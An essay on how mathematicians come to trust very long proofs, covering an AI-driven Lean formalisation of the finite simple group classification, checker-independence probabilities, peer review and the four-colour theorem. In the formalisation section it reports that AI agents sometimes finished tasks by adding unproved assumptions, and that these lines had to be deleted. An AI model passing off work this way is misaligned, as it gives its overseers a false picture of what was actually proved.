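Habgood-Coote and Tanswell think philosophers have focused too much on a single reader when describing the virtues of a proof. One example is Easwaran's idea that a proof should be *convertible*, meaning that someone with a counterexample to the theorem could trace it back through the proof to the step that failed. If a 27th sporadic group turned up, an author must have wrongly ruled it out somewhere in the 500 articles. One person might never find the error, but a hundred specialists could each test the new group against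 the part they knew. The proof would then be convertible for the community but not for any one member. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell conclude that any account of the theorem's standing must include the community.

Habgood-Coote, in *Group Knowledge, Questions, and the Division of Epistemic Labour*, proposes that a group can know an answer because its members know parts of it, as long as the whole answer is available for the group to act on. On this view, group theorists did not know the classification in 1983, since nobody had the quasithin part. They had a much better claim to know it after Aschbacher and Smith's volumes and the later repair. They could lose that knowledge if everyone who could put the parts together retired, even if the written proof remained complete.

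This seems a better description than saying that Gorenstein or anyone else knew the theorem on behalf of the others. But it assumes that all the parts were sound, when one was not.

### Twenty-four days in October

Formalising the classification of finite simple groups had long seemed infeasible. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, one contributor suggests that even the second-generation proof might be "too ambitious to contemplate at the moment". Axiom formalised the longer first-generation proof. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list the 715 papers and books it draws on in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

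Axiom's staff started on 1 October 2026 by dividing the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, and dozens of AI agents began claiming tasks the next day. They built on about 1.2 million lines from the project that Nie and colleagues had begun. The whole job took 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean.

Dividing the work caused the agents some of the same trouble it caused the human authors. 机器之心 reports that an agent would sometimes complete its task by adding an unproved assumption. Its argument was valid but did not establish what the rest of the project needed. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that rested on such assumptions. An unproved assumption might go unnoticed in a collection of articles, but it could not in the finished proof, because Lean will not apply a theorem until someone has proved every condition it requires.

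Translating the old articles turned up many mistakes. Most were misprints, errors in tables or missing conditions, but Axiom counted 34 "noteworthy deviations" from the published record that it had to resolve. One was in Aschbacher and Smith's own volumes on the quasithin case. A lemma states that two quantities are equal, but the agents found an example in which one is 1 where the equation requires 2. Replacing the equation with an inequality made the lemma correct, but a later argument had used the equation, so the team had to extend an earlier part of the proof to cover the cases left open.

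### A false step from 1986

The most serious problem was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains the term "unbalanced". A *normal* subgroup is one along which a group can break down. For a finite group G, let O(G) be the largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements. If t is an involution in G, then O(C(t)) is the corresponding subgroup of the centraliser C(t) of t. G is unbalanced if, for some t, O(C(t)) does not lie inside O(G).

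The alternating group on seven objects is an example. Let t swap object 1 with 2 and object 3 with 4. Any element that commutes with t must map the set {5, 6, 7} to itself. The three rotations of 5, 6 and 7, including the identity, form a normal subgroup of odd order in the centraliser of t. But the alternating group is simple and has even order, so its largest normal subgroup of odd order contains only the identity. That subgroup does not contain the other two rotations, so the group is unbalanced.

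The theorem determines which groups can be unbalanced, and the classification needs it to draw conclusions about a whole group from its centralisers. Axiom began with a proof John Walter published in 1986. Walter relied on the claim that, for any group in a certain family of simple groups, every simple piece of the centraliser of a suitable involution is also in the family.

The agents found a counterexample, PSL₂(49), a simple group made from two-by-two matrices with entries from a number system of 49 elements. Raising every entry to the seventh power is a symmetry of the group, and doing it twice changes nothing, because every x in that system satisfies x⁴⁹ = x. The matrices it leaves unchanged include a copy of the smaller group PSL₂(7). Walter's family contains PSL₂(49) but not PSL₂(7). The exclusion is related to 7 being one less than a power of two, according to another Chinese report,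 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

Axiom could have taken an argument from the second-generation proof, but that would have meant formalising many more results. It consulted Lyons and Solomon instead. A theory that Solomon developed in 1976 suggested another route, and the agents used it to prove a new result, which Axiom calls "Preservation of simple tops". Combined with known theorems, this result gave the part of the Unbalanced Group Theorem that the classification needs. After the formalisation was finished, Axiom's mathematicians noticed a shorter route that uses the older methods and not the new result.

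Lyons and Solomon responded to the error by helping to work around it. Axiom has promised to release its full list of corrections in consultation with experts on the original proof. Until other group theorists have gone through that list, the count of 34 reflects the company's own judgement of which deviations matter, and Axiom describes the review of its code as a self-assessment. Any specialist can, however, check the counterexample by hand. Readers still have to confirm that the formal definitions are the right ones, and Kevin Buzzard wrote in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that he had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

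### Forty years of trust

People who cited the classification between 1986 and 2026 were right about the theorem, but the first-generation articles did not prove it as written, and apparently nobody had pointed out Walter's mistake in print. This raises the question of whether the community knew the theorem despite the flawed proof.

The group theorists had far better grounds for confidence than the mathematicians who had believed Kempe's proof. When Heawood found the fault in that proof, nobody had another to offer, and mathematicians did not find one until 1976. The group theorists already had what they needed to repair their proof, although they did not know that it needed repair. Solomon's theory was ten years old when Walter's paper came out, and the shorter route that Axiom found later also uses first-generation methods. A strict philosopher could still say that the group theorists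 lacked knowledge, because the argument they were actually relying on was unsound.

It is harder to say why the theorem survived, but Steingart's history suggests one explanation. If the articles were shorthand for what the specialists understood, their confidence did not depend on every printed line, and they could have understood the mathematics correctly even where an article was wrong. The counterexample partly fits this explanation. PSL₂(49) and PSL₂(7) were both familiar groups already on the list, so Walter had lost track of where a known group belonged rather than overlooked an unknown one.

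But the 1983 announcement also rested on specialists' understanding, and it was premature by two decades. We cannot tell from one theorem that survived an audit how often expert confidence makes up for errors in published proofs, especially since this one was important and attracted far more attention than most. Aschbacher, quoted by 虎嗅网, thought it impossible to write a very long and complicated argument without making mistakes.

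Forty years without a complaint was poor evidence that Walter's paper was correct, because probably few people were reading it. Specialists who wanted to secure the classification had good reason to work on the second-generation proof instead, and anyone who only needed the theorem had little reason to open the paper. Those relying on the result would have done better to ask who had last worked through the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and whether anyone had proved it in another way.

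The repair also supports Steingart's worry about retirement. When the agents found the false step, Axiom went to two of the mathematicians who had worked on the original proof, and the idea that helped was fifty years old. Their help may not have been essential, since the shorter route turned up soon afterwards. A computer can now recheck the proof's 43.1 million lines of Lean without them, but the code doesn't replace someone who can explain how the proof works.

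## How much agreement among checkers is worth

Forty years without a complaint about Walter's paper would have been much stronger evidence if several specialists had been working through it. A simple probability calculation shows how much stronger, and why adding more specialists eventually stops helping.

### Counting checkers

Let p be the probability that a proof is sound before anyone checks it. Suppose a checker always passes a sound proof and misses the fatal error in an unsound one with probability m. If n people check an unsound proof independently, the probability that they all miss the error is mⁿ.

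A proof can then come through all n checks because it is sound, which has probability p, or because it is unsound and everybody missed the error, which has probability (1 − p)mⁿ. Given that nobody found a fatal error, the probability that the proof is sound is

p / (p + (1 − p)mⁿ)

Suppose a new proof has an 80% chance of being sound, and each checker would miss a fatal error 30% of the time. After three clean reports, the probability that the proof is sound is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.027), or about 0.993. The chance of a fatal error has fallen from one in five to about one in 150, although none of the checkers is especially good.

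However, three people who learned the subject from the same teachers may all accept the same bad step. A *correlated error* is a mistake that several checkers tend to miss together because they share a blind spot. Let c be the probability that the fatal error, if there is one, lies where none of the checkers would see it. All n checkers then miss it with probability c + (1 − c)mⁿ, which replaces mⁿ in the formula. With c at 0.1, three clean reports give a confidence of only 0.970.

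| Checkers | Confidence if independent | Confidence with a 10% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.930 | 0.915 |
| 2 | 0.978 | 0.957 |
| 3 | 0.993 | 0.970 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.975 |
| 10 | over 0.9999 | 0.976 |

Confidence in the last column can never exceed 0.976, because the chance that every checker misses the error never falls below c. Two independent checkers therefore justify more confidence than any number who may share the blind spot. With three checkers, halving c to 0.05 would raise confidence to 0.981, which is higher than adding checkers could raise it with c unchanged.

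The starting probability matters even more. Most claimed proofs of famous conjectures are wrong, so suppose p is 0.1. Three independent checkers would raise it to 0.80. With the possible blind spot, three would raise it only to 0.47, and no number of checkers could raise it above 0.53. This is a good reason to want a different kind of check for a spectacular claim, not just more readers.

### Checkers who differ

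According to Andersen, Andersen and Sørensen (2021), in *The role of testimony in mathematics*, many mathematicians will use a result in their own proofs without checking it only if several experts say they have checked it. Andersen and colleagues argue that this is sensible because experts validate a proof in different ways, depending on what they know and how they prefer to work. Each additional expert then has a real chance of catching what the others missed.

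Experts may also be less valuable when their verdicts influence one another. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, calls experts autonomous to the extent that other experts' acceptance of a claim does not directly influence their own. Autonomous experts may still exchange arguments, as long as they judge the arguments for themselves. They may even privately believe a colleague's verdict, as a doctor might believe the first diagnosis but set it aside to give a genuine second opinion.

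Dellsén offers a proof that, other things being equal, agreement among more autonomous experts is a better sign of truth. He compares two groups of the same size and makes two assumptions to keep the comparison fair:

- Each expert in one group is as likely to accept the hypothesis as a counterpart in the other.
- If the hypothesis is true, the two groups are equally likely to accept it unanimously.

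The less autonomous experts tend to accept or reject things together, so overall they unanimously accept the hypothesis more often than the more autonomous experts do. By the second assumption, this is not so in cases where the hypothesis is true. All the extra agreement must therefore occur when the hypothesis is false, which makes their unanimous acceptance weaker evidence for it.

Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, objects that the second assumption already determines the answer. If the groups were instead equally likely to agree on a *false* hypothesis, the same reasoning would favour the less autonomous group. For example, suppose a hypothesis is as likely to be true as false, and each of two experts accepts 80% of true hypotheses and 20% of false ones. If they decide independently, both accept 64% of the true ones and 4% of the false ones, so a hypothesis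 they both accept has a 94% chance of being true. If influencing each other raises their joint acceptance of false hypotheses to 15% and changes nothing else, that chance drops to 81%. If it instead raises only their joint acceptance of true ones, to 75%, the chance rises to 95%.

Dellsén also gives a version of the proof that replaces the disputed assumption with a condition about how the groups' degrees of dependence compare with their chances of agreeing on the truth. But given the first assumption, this condition is equivalent to the conclusion. Wright is correct that probability alone cannot show that autonomy makes experts reliable.

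For proofs, though, Dellsén's assumption is fairly close to the truth. Competent checkers should all pass a sound proof eventually, whether or not they confer, so if conferring makes them agree more often, the extra agreement will mostly be about unsound proofs. The formula for n checkers relies on the same idea. But conferring can also help people find errors. Wright imagines two experts, Iris and Jill, who can each rule out only some of the alternatives to a hypothesis but can rule out enough of them together.

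According to Wright, autonomy is valuable because it brings more critical viewpoints to bear on a claim. Ten identical experts who decide separately are like one person checking the same evidence ten times. Keeping checkers apart stops them from copying one another's mistakes, but it doesn't remove a blind spot they all acquired in graduate school. To avoid a shared blind spot, an editor has to choose people with different training.

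### What referees check

Most mathematics papers get only one technical referee. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2023) interviewed 95 people, nearly all of them editors of mathematics journals, and collected 100 technical reports. Refereeing a paper took eight to ten hours on average, though one interviewee remembered spending about six weeks on nothing else. One editor said that having two people duplicate such work was a waste of time.

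Referees seldom read line by line. They look for the main structure of the argument and concentrate on the steps they would not know how to carry out themselves. One interviewee said that an expert handed a 70-page solution to a well-known problem might open it at page 37, because the expert had already thought about the problem and knew where the difficulty had to be. Another had recently reviewed a 34-page paper, found the first part excellent, and simply believed the second because it was very plausible.

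This is probably the best use of ten hours, but it suggests that c is not small. Specialists who know where to expect trouble tend to look in the same places and skip the same routine steps. Authors skip those steps too, and as one of Greiffenhagen's interviewees pointed out, a mistake has to be somewhere the author cannot see it.

The value of m also depends on how someone reads. Nick Katz listened to Andrew Wiles give a lecture course on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and did not notice a fundamental flaw in it. When Katz later refereed the proof, he emailed Wiles frequent questions, and one of them exposed the flaw. A clean report therefore means little unless the reader knows what the referee did. In a small survey by Geist and colleagues, only half of 13 editors expected referees to check every detail. Referees also differ in what they report, from certifying that everything is correct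 to admitting that they did not check it all.

Referees find many gaps, which authors can usually fill, but they rarely find mistakes that destroy a result. Editors nevertheless trust a refereed paper more than one that has only appeared online. That seems reasonable, since even one reader with a 0.5 chance of missing an error (m = 0.5) would raise the probability that a result is correct from 0.8 to 0.89. This gain is modest, and one editor similarly said that peer review "adds a bit of certainty".

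### How many errors get through

Nobody knows what share of published proofs are unsound, and for a long time the evidence was mostly anecdotal. Greiffenhagen mentions Maurice Lecat's 1935 collection of 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians, and an editor's half-joking remark that 50% of printed mathematics papers are flawed. Neither gives an error rate usable in a calculation.

AI systems have now searched enough papers to give rough estimates of how often papers contain errors. Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich reports a search for counterexamples to the claims in 656 mathematics preprints posted before August 2026 (*AI reviews are the new normal*, Proofs and Prompts, 2026). A central claim needed reworking in about 6% of them. Another 30% contained an easily repaired error, and 28% had a gap in the literal wording, though the intended meaning was clear. The search found no counterexample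 in the remaining 36%.

Among 137 preprints from August and September 2026, 61% had no counterexample, and only two had a major problem. Gehrunger says many colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, which may explain the improvement. A later search with similar models may also find less because authors have already removed the errors such models can detect, though any others would remain.

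A search for counterexamples can only find false statements. It would not have caught Kempe's faulty proof of the four-colour theorem, because the theorem is true. The share of preprints with an unsound proof could therefore be well above 6%, although refereeing presumably removes some of them before publication.

Even the most selective journals print statements that are false as worded. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes an audit of 50 papers from one of the field's leading journals. People translated theorems from the papers into a formal language, and AI models then checked the translations for mistakes. For seven papers, the models found that a theorem was false as printed because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. For eleven others, the mistake was in the translation.

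That second number is a reason for caution about larger projects. In December 2026 Google DeepMind released formal versions of about 28,000 papers and marked 1,109 of them as having a key claim that the formalisation had disproved. 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), a Chinese report on the release, notes that DeepMind itself says such a mismatch does not mean the paper is wrong. AI agents had reviewed the results, but nobody had yet contacted the papers' authors. Until someone separates errors in the formalisation from errors in the papers, the 1,109 papers are worth rereading, but we can infer little from them about the error rate.

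A small sample in which a human checked every result looks more encouraging. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes having AI examine a few dozen published papers in areas of personal interest. It flagged mistakes in five of them, and all five mistakes were real. One was in a 2023 paper by Castillo-Ramirez, who had privately doubted the calculation for some time. Castillo-Ramirez adds that mathematicians rarely correct such mistakes in print. Specialists share corrections with one another, but an outsider who finds the paper in a library has no way to learn of them.

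None of this shows how many errors the AI models missed. Measuring that requires giving them papers with known mistakes. *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) describes how Alexis Akira Toda did this with four published papers in economic theory. No model located a true error without substantial human guidance. Four papers are very few, and the models have improved since June 2026, but an AI report that finds no errors should still count for less than a flagged error that has been confirmed.

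Having a second model check the first may not help. The pipeline in *To Err Is Human* (2025), an audit of published papers about AI, uses one model to detect errors and another to discard false alarms. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) warns that a judge from the same family as the model it checks may share its blind spot. Copies of one model could be the clearest real example of Wright's ten identical experts.

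### Small risks in a long proof

If a fair number of ordinary papers contain errors, a proof made of hundreds of papers looks unlikely to be correct. David Hume raised a similar worry in the eighteenth century, when he observed that the chance of a slip grows with every step of a calculation. Avigad (2020), in *Reliability of mathematical inference*, calculates that if a reader has a 1% chance of misjudging each step, the chance of judging a whole proof correctly is 37% for 100 steps and under 2% for 400.

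If mathematicians made only one error in every thousand pages, a 15,000-page proof would contain 15 errors on average, and the chance that it contained none would be about one in three million. The classification of finite simple groups is about that long. Axiom's 34 noteworthy deviations suggest that the real error rate is, if anything, higher, so a proof of that length almost certainly contains an error.

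A proof can contain errors and still establish its theorem, because authors can repair most errors. If one error in a hundred is beyond repair, a proof expected to contain 15 errors has an 86% chance of containing no fatal one. Avigad points out that the structure of mathematics makes repairs easier. Authors break a proof into lemmas, and anyone using a lemma needs only its statement, so authors can replace the lemma's proof without changing anything else.

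But nobody has measured how often repair fails, and the answer depends heavily on that rate. In Gehrunger's older sample, about one in eleven of the papers with any counterexample had a major problem. If each of the 15 errors had a one in eleven chance of being fatal, the chance that none was fatal would be about one in four. That is probably too low, because "major" in that study meant that a central claim needed reworking, and the paper's author may well manage that. Still, the defence can't rest entirely on the possibility of repair.

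Mathematicians also test results by using them. Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that mistakes are usually found when somebody, often the original author, tries to apply a result or prove it another way. In one case, a doctoral student was presenting his finished result at the blackboard when his supervisor saw that it could not be true. The student's computations were correct, but he had relied on a published paper that contained an error.

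Avigad argues that good mathematical style exposes errors in this way. Mathematicians like to state a lemma with the weakest sufficient assumptions, which encourages readers to look for a counterexample. He also recalls a talk in which Jonathan Borwein showed a computer's answer to a long sum. Every term was zero or more, but the answer was negative. Borwein was pleased that the program's error was so obvious, because nobody would be fooled by it.

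Using a theorem tests whether it is true much better than it tests whether its proof is sound, because a true theorem with a bad proof will never lead anyone into a contradiction. Results that nobody uses don't get tested this way, so an error in a paper nobody opens can last indefinitely.

The remaining reply to Hume is that a proof is seldom a single chain. In Avigad's example, there are three independent ways to reach a result, each with a one-in-four chance of failing, so the chance that all three fail is one in 64. *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (Viteri and DeDeo, 2020) applies the idea within one proof. A chain of 20 steps with a 1% risk at each has an 18% chance of containing an error. If the same 20 steps form two separate ten-step routes to the conclusion, the chance that both routes fail is under 1%.

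Viteri and DeDeo extracted the network of dependencies from 48 computer-checked proofs and simulated a fallible reader moving around each network. The reader's belief in a claim depends on both the claims that support it and the claims that follow from it, because a sensible consequence makes its premises more credible. As the error rate per step falls, confidence throughout the proof jumps from doubt to near certainty, which Viteri and DeDeo call an epistemic phase transition. At an error rate of 1% per step, confidence in the final theorem was above 99% for most of the proofs. It reached 98.9% for the four-colour theorem, whose network has more than 12,000 claims, although a single chain of that length would almost certainly contain an error at that error rate.

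The simulation may well describe how mathematicians become confident, but, as Viteri and DeDeo stress, it does not show that their confidence is justified. A false theorem can have many reasonable-looking consequences, and belief in it could spread as explosively as belief in a true one. They had no comparable collection of invalid proofs, so they could not test whether networks of bad arguments look different. Several arguments for a conclusion also make it more secure only if they are independent. Two proofs that rely on the same false lemma will both fail, and two checkers with the same blind spot will miss the same error.

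### Belief as a social process

Repair, use and alternative proofs all come from other people after the author has finished a proof. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, built a theory of mathematical belief on these activities. In their account, a proof is a message that its author tries out on colleagues, circulates as a draft and sends to referees. Readers who believe it restate it in their own terms, generalise it, use it in other proofs and connect it with other fields. If it survives enough of this, the community considers it true.

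De Millo and colleagues note that two mathematicians are unlikely to restate a result in exactly the same way, and that the law of quadratic reciprocity has more than fifty proofs. This variety makes the social process a good remedy for correlated error, because checkers approach the result from different directions. This is a convincing description of how famous theorems earn their standing, and Greiffenhagen's editors said much the same forty years later.

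De Millo and colleagues' account gives less reason to trust the rest of mathematics. They cite an estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, and they say that most are ignored. The social process they describe gives no reason to trust a theorem that never went through it. Even when the process explains why people believe a theorem, it may not make them right. Mathematicians accepted Kempe's flawed proof for eleven years.

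De Millo and colleagues were really arguing against attempts to prove formally that computer programs work as intended. They argued that such verifications "cannot really be read", so nobody can discuss, restate or generalise them, and people must either believe them blindly or not at all. Lipton (2019) recalls in *A Polemical Overreach?* that when an editor chose the paper for a collection of classics, a colleague of the editor objected to its tone, calling it a "polemical overreach".

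The charge is fair on this point. Someone can have good evidence that a checking program is reliable without reading what it checked, much as people trust a calculator that has been right before. De Millo and colleagues also expected that almost no theorem would ever receive a complete formal proof, and the 43.1 million lines of formal proof for the finite simple groups alone show that this prediction was badly wrong.

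One of their own examples suggests a limit to what mathematicians can settle by conversation. Two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, announced contradictory results about the same homotopy group, an algebraic object that records information about the shape of a space. The groups exchanged their proofs, which involved complicated calculations. Each had every reason to find a mistake in the other's proof, but neither could. Then a third group produced another proof, which agreed with the American result, and the Japanese group withdrew to think again. Working out the answer again settled the question, at least provisionally, after careful reading had failed to.

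## The four-colour theorem and calculation too long to read

For ten years the four-colour theorem seemed to have two independent proofs, but both were faulty. The barrister Alfred Kempe published the first in 1879, and Peter Guthrie Tait published the second a year later. The graph theorist Robin Thomas, in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, records that Heawood exposed the mistake in Kempe's proof in 1890 and Julius Petersen found a gap in Tait's in 1891. The agreement between the two proofs had been poor evidence that either was sound, since two bad arguments can easily reach the same true conclusion.

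### Kempe's argument

Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. Four colours are enough for any map with fewer countries. Kempe tried to show that this smallest counterexample cannot exist. Cayley had already shown that it is enough to consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at every corner.

All such maps obey Euler's formula,

countries + corners = borders + 2

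where the area outside the map counts as a country. Give each country a score of 6 minus its number of borders. Each border belongs to two countries and has a corner at each end, and three borders meet at each corner. It follows from the formula that the scores add up to exactly 12. The surface of a cube, for example, is a map of six countries with four borders each, and 6 × 2 = 12. Since the total is positive, at least one country must have a positive score, which means that it has five borders or fewer.

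Countries with two, three, four and five borders form an *unavoidable set*, because every map of this kind contains at least one of them. Kempe then tried to show that each is *reducible*, meaning that it cannot occur in a smallest counterexample.

A country with only two or three borders is easy to colour. We can shrink it to a point, colour the remaining smaller map with four colours, and put the country back. Its neighbours use at most three colours, so at least one is left for it.

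A country X with four neighbours takes more work, because they might be red, blue, green and yellow, in that order around it. Kempe started from the red neighbour and followed the chain of all the countries that can be reached from it through only red and green countries.

- If the chain does not reach the green neighbour, swap red and green throughout it. The red neighbour turns green, and X can be red.
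- If it does reach the green neighbour, the chain and X form a closed ring, with the blue neighbour on one side and the yellow neighbour on the other. No chain of blue and yellow countries can cross that ring. Swapping blue and yellow in the blue neighbour's chain therefore turns that neighbour yellow without changing the yellow one, and X can be blue.

If X has five neighbours, they may have all four colours between them, with one colour appearing twice. Kempe needed two swaps to free a colour for X. Each swap works by itself, but as Gonthier explains in *Formal Proof*, making one can change the chains the other depends on. Heawood could not repair this, but he kept enough of the argument to prove that five colours always suffice.

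### From four cases to two thousand

Because Kempe's method failed for a single pentagon, mathematicians looked for larger groups of countries on which it would work. In 1904 Paul Wernicke proved that a map whose countries all have at least five borders must contain two neighbouring pentagons or a pentagon next to a hexagon. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, proves this by *discharging*, a method Heinrich Heesch invented later. It treats each country's score as an electric charge that can move to other countries.

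1. Suppose that a map contains neither arrangement. Every neighbour of a pentagon then has at least seven borders.
2. Each pentagon has a charge of 1, each hexagon 0, each heptagon −1, each octagon −2, and so on. The total is 12.
3. Let each pentagon give a fifth of a unit to each of its five neighbours. Every pentagon now has a charge of 0, and the total is still 12.
4. A heptagon could end up with a positive charge only if at least six of its seven neighbours were pentagons. Two of those would be next to each other, which the first step rules out. An octagon can receive at most 8/5, which is too little to cancel −2, and larger countries fall further short.
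5. No country has a positive charge, but the total is 12, which is a contradiction.

Wernicke hoped that both arrangements would turn out to be reducible, but the search had to go much further. In 1913 George Birkhoff found a reducible cluster of four pentagons. The six countries around it can be coloured in 31 essentially different ways. Sixteen of these colourings extend directly to the four pentagons, and the other fifteen do so after some of Kempe's swaps.

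A patient person can check 31 colourings, but a ring of 14 countries has 199,291. Edward Moore later constructed a map that contains no reducible configuration with a ring of 11 or fewer countries, so any proof of this kind needs at least one configuration with a ring of 12 or more. A ring of 12 already has 22,144 colourings, so a proof of this kind short enough to check by hand is almost certainly impossible.

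Heesch nevertheless thought that a finite list would be enough. In a 1948 talk in Kiel, he said that there might be ten thousand configurations to examine and that he had checked five hundred, at about one a day. Wolfgang Haken, then a student, was in the audience.

A false alarm in 1971 showed how fragile such a proof could be. Yoshio Shimamoto, who ran the computer centre at Brookhaven National Laboratory, showed that the theorem would follow if one configuration was reducible by Kempe's swaps alone. Heesch recognised it from his list of configurations with this property. Rumours of a proof spread, but Shimamoto wanted the configuration rechecked, and a 26-hour computer run showed that it did not have the property.

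### The proof of 1976

Haken and Kenneth Appel, at the University of Illinois, avoided relying on any one configuration. They built their unavoidable set by hand, adjusting the discharging rules as they went, and tested each configuration by computer. If a test took more than 90 minutes on one machine, or 30 on a faster one, they dropped the configuration and changed the rules to produce others.

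Appel and Haken's final procedure had 487 discharging rules. They examined about 10,000 neighbourhoods of countries by hand and tested some 2,000 configurations by computer, using about 1,200 hours of computer time. They estimated that checking the output for one of the harder configurations by hand would take someone five years of 40-hour weeks. Their July 1976 preprint listed 1,936 configurations. They cut the list to 1,482 for publication in 1977 by removing repeats and configurations that contained smaller ones on the list.

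Laurel Appel, one of the children whom Appel and Haken recruited to help, spent a month checking 700 pages of detailed working. She found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors, and corrected all but fifty herself. Repairing the rest took five days. Haken was impressed by how stable the proof was. If a configuration was faulty, they could easily replace it, so he and Appel felt that they effectively had thousands of proofs. Being able to replace configurations is a good answer to worries about a slip in one diagram, but a poor one to worries about the testing program, because a fault in the program could affect the replacements too.

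The proof also had unusually good referees. Frank Allaire, who checked the reducibility part, had been a few months from finishing a proof of his own and had better methods for testing configurations. Jean Mayer went through the discharging arguments step by step with Appel in Montpellier.

Many mathematicians were still uneasy. When Haken presented the proof in Toronto in August 1976, the audience applauded politely, and several people suggested that the printouts might hide an error. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, repeat Appel's account of a talk at Berkeley, where listeners over forty could not believe a proof by computer and those under forty could not believe 700 pages of hand calculation.

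The younger listeners had the better reason for doubt. Ulrich Schmidt, a German engineering student, spent a year on the hand-checked part for a master's thesis and got through about 40% of it. He found a mistake that took Haken two weeks to correct and that probably started rumours in the early 1980s that the proof had collapsed. Appel and Haken published a correction and an explanation, and nobody has found a fatal error. But in 1998 Thomas still knew of no independent check of that whole part. Anyone who accepted the theorem in 1977 was relying mainly on the authors and two referees, as well as on a machine.

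### Doing the calculation again

Thomas and three other graph theorists, Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders and Paul Seymour, tried to check the 1976 proof. They gave up after a week and spent a year producing their own. *The Four-Colour Theorem* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 1994; journal publication 1997) gives a proof that follows the same general method but needs only 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. They used a computer for the unavoidability part as well, because they trusted it more than their own checking of so many cases.

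Others then wrote new programs to do the same work. Tom Fowler, one of Thomas's students, verified the reducibility part. Another, Christopher Carl Heckman, wrote a separate version of the unavoidability part in a different programming language. Gašper Fijavž, a student of Bojan Mohar, confirmed both parts with his own programs. Thomas acknowledged that nobody had proved the compilers or the hardware correct, but he thought a person checking the same cases was far more likely to slip than different machines were to all make the same error.

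Gonthier points out that running the same code again is weak evidence, because the most common cause of "computer" error is a mistake by the programmer, which every run repeats. Writing a new program is a much better check, but even separate programs can share an error if the programmers misunderstood what the programs were supposed to compute.

In 2000, Gonthier tried to remove that risk for part of the 1997 code by proving formally that it did what it was meant to do. He succeeded, but then had to ask whether he had stated its purpose correctly. He decided to formalise the entire theorem in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, and finished in 2005. The central step was to prove, once, that if a certain program returns "true" for a configuration, the configuration is reducible. Coq could then run the program on all 633. Wilson puts the finished proof at about sixty thousand lines. Instead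 of trusting the 1997 programs, readers now had to trust Coq and agree with Gonthier's definitions of "map" and "four-colourable".

Each repetition addressed a particular doubt. The 1997 proof replaced the hand-checking that few people had followed, the students' programs guarded against coding mistakes, and the formal proof connected the code to the theorem. Nobody had yet read the whole calculation, but much less could be wrong with it. All the versions share Heesch's strategy, so they are not completely independent, but this matters little because the strategy is the part that people can check themselves.

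People also accepted the theorem for weaker reasons. Lipton (2009), in *the four color theorem*, tended to believe the 1976 proof was correct but admitted having no first-hand knowledge. Lipton knew Appel's son and liked Haken's insistence that he and Appel had done only the last fifth of the work. Lipton reports that some people regard the 1997 proof as the first complete one.

### Tymoczko's argument

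The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko published the best-known objection in 1979, when the only proof was Appel and Haken's. He argued that mathematicians knew the theorem, but in a new way. Secco and Pereira reconstruct the argument roughly as follows.

1. Traditional proofs have three features. They convince mathematicians, they are surveyable, and someone could write them out formally.
2. The proof of the four-colour theorem is convincing and formalisable. It is not surveyable, because no one could verify the computer's calculations in a lifetime.
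3. Mathematicians fill this gap by trusting the computer, and their trust depends on facts about machines and programs that they can learn only from experience.
4. Running the program is therefore a kind of experiment. The four-colour theorem is the first that mathematicians know *a posteriori*, which means partly from experience, and not *a priori*, which means by reasoning alone.
5. Anyone who accepts the theorem must also accept a change in what "proof" means.

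Tymoczko concluded that mathematics can contain the same kind of error as experimental science, and that its theorems are no more certain than a scientific result can be.

Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, notes that "convincing" in the first premise means convincing to mathematicians, and that acceptance by the mathematical community is enough. By that standard Kempe's argument was convincing for eleven years, and it was also easy to survey. It lacked only the third feature, formalisability, because one of its steps did not follow. Tymoczko worried that using computers lets in errors that readers would have caught, but Kempe's readers had missed his error throughout those eleven years.

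"Surveyable" is even less clear. Secco and Pereira complain that Tymoczko sometimes means that a reader can take in a proof at a glance and sometimes that a reader can check every step. They recommend O. Bradley Bassler's distinction between *local* surveyability, the ability to check each step, and *global* surveyability, the ability to grasp why steps of that kind are enough to prove the theorem. The 1976 proof fails the local test but does quite well on the global one. Someone who has followed the argument about four borders and Wernicke's argument about pentagons understands why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations would prove the theorem.

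### Four replies

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with our checking of it. If I cannot follow a good mathematician's complicated proof, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and the same is true of a computer's proof that no mathematician can follow. Worries about mistakes are about whether the proof is correct. This seems right, so we need not conclude that "proof" has changed its meaning. But mathematicians still need some reason to think that the computer has produced a correct proof, and Teller's distinction does not show that they can have such a reason without relying on experience.

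Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker denied that the need for experience in mathematical proof was new. A person who works through a long calculation on paper relies on eyesight, attention and legible handwriting, and Laurel Appel's 800 mistakes show how unsafe that reliance can be. But their reply concedes much to Tymoczko, because they agree that the grounds for the four-colour theorem are partly empirical and add that the same was already true of many other theorems. They reject only the claim that this dependence on experience began with the computer.

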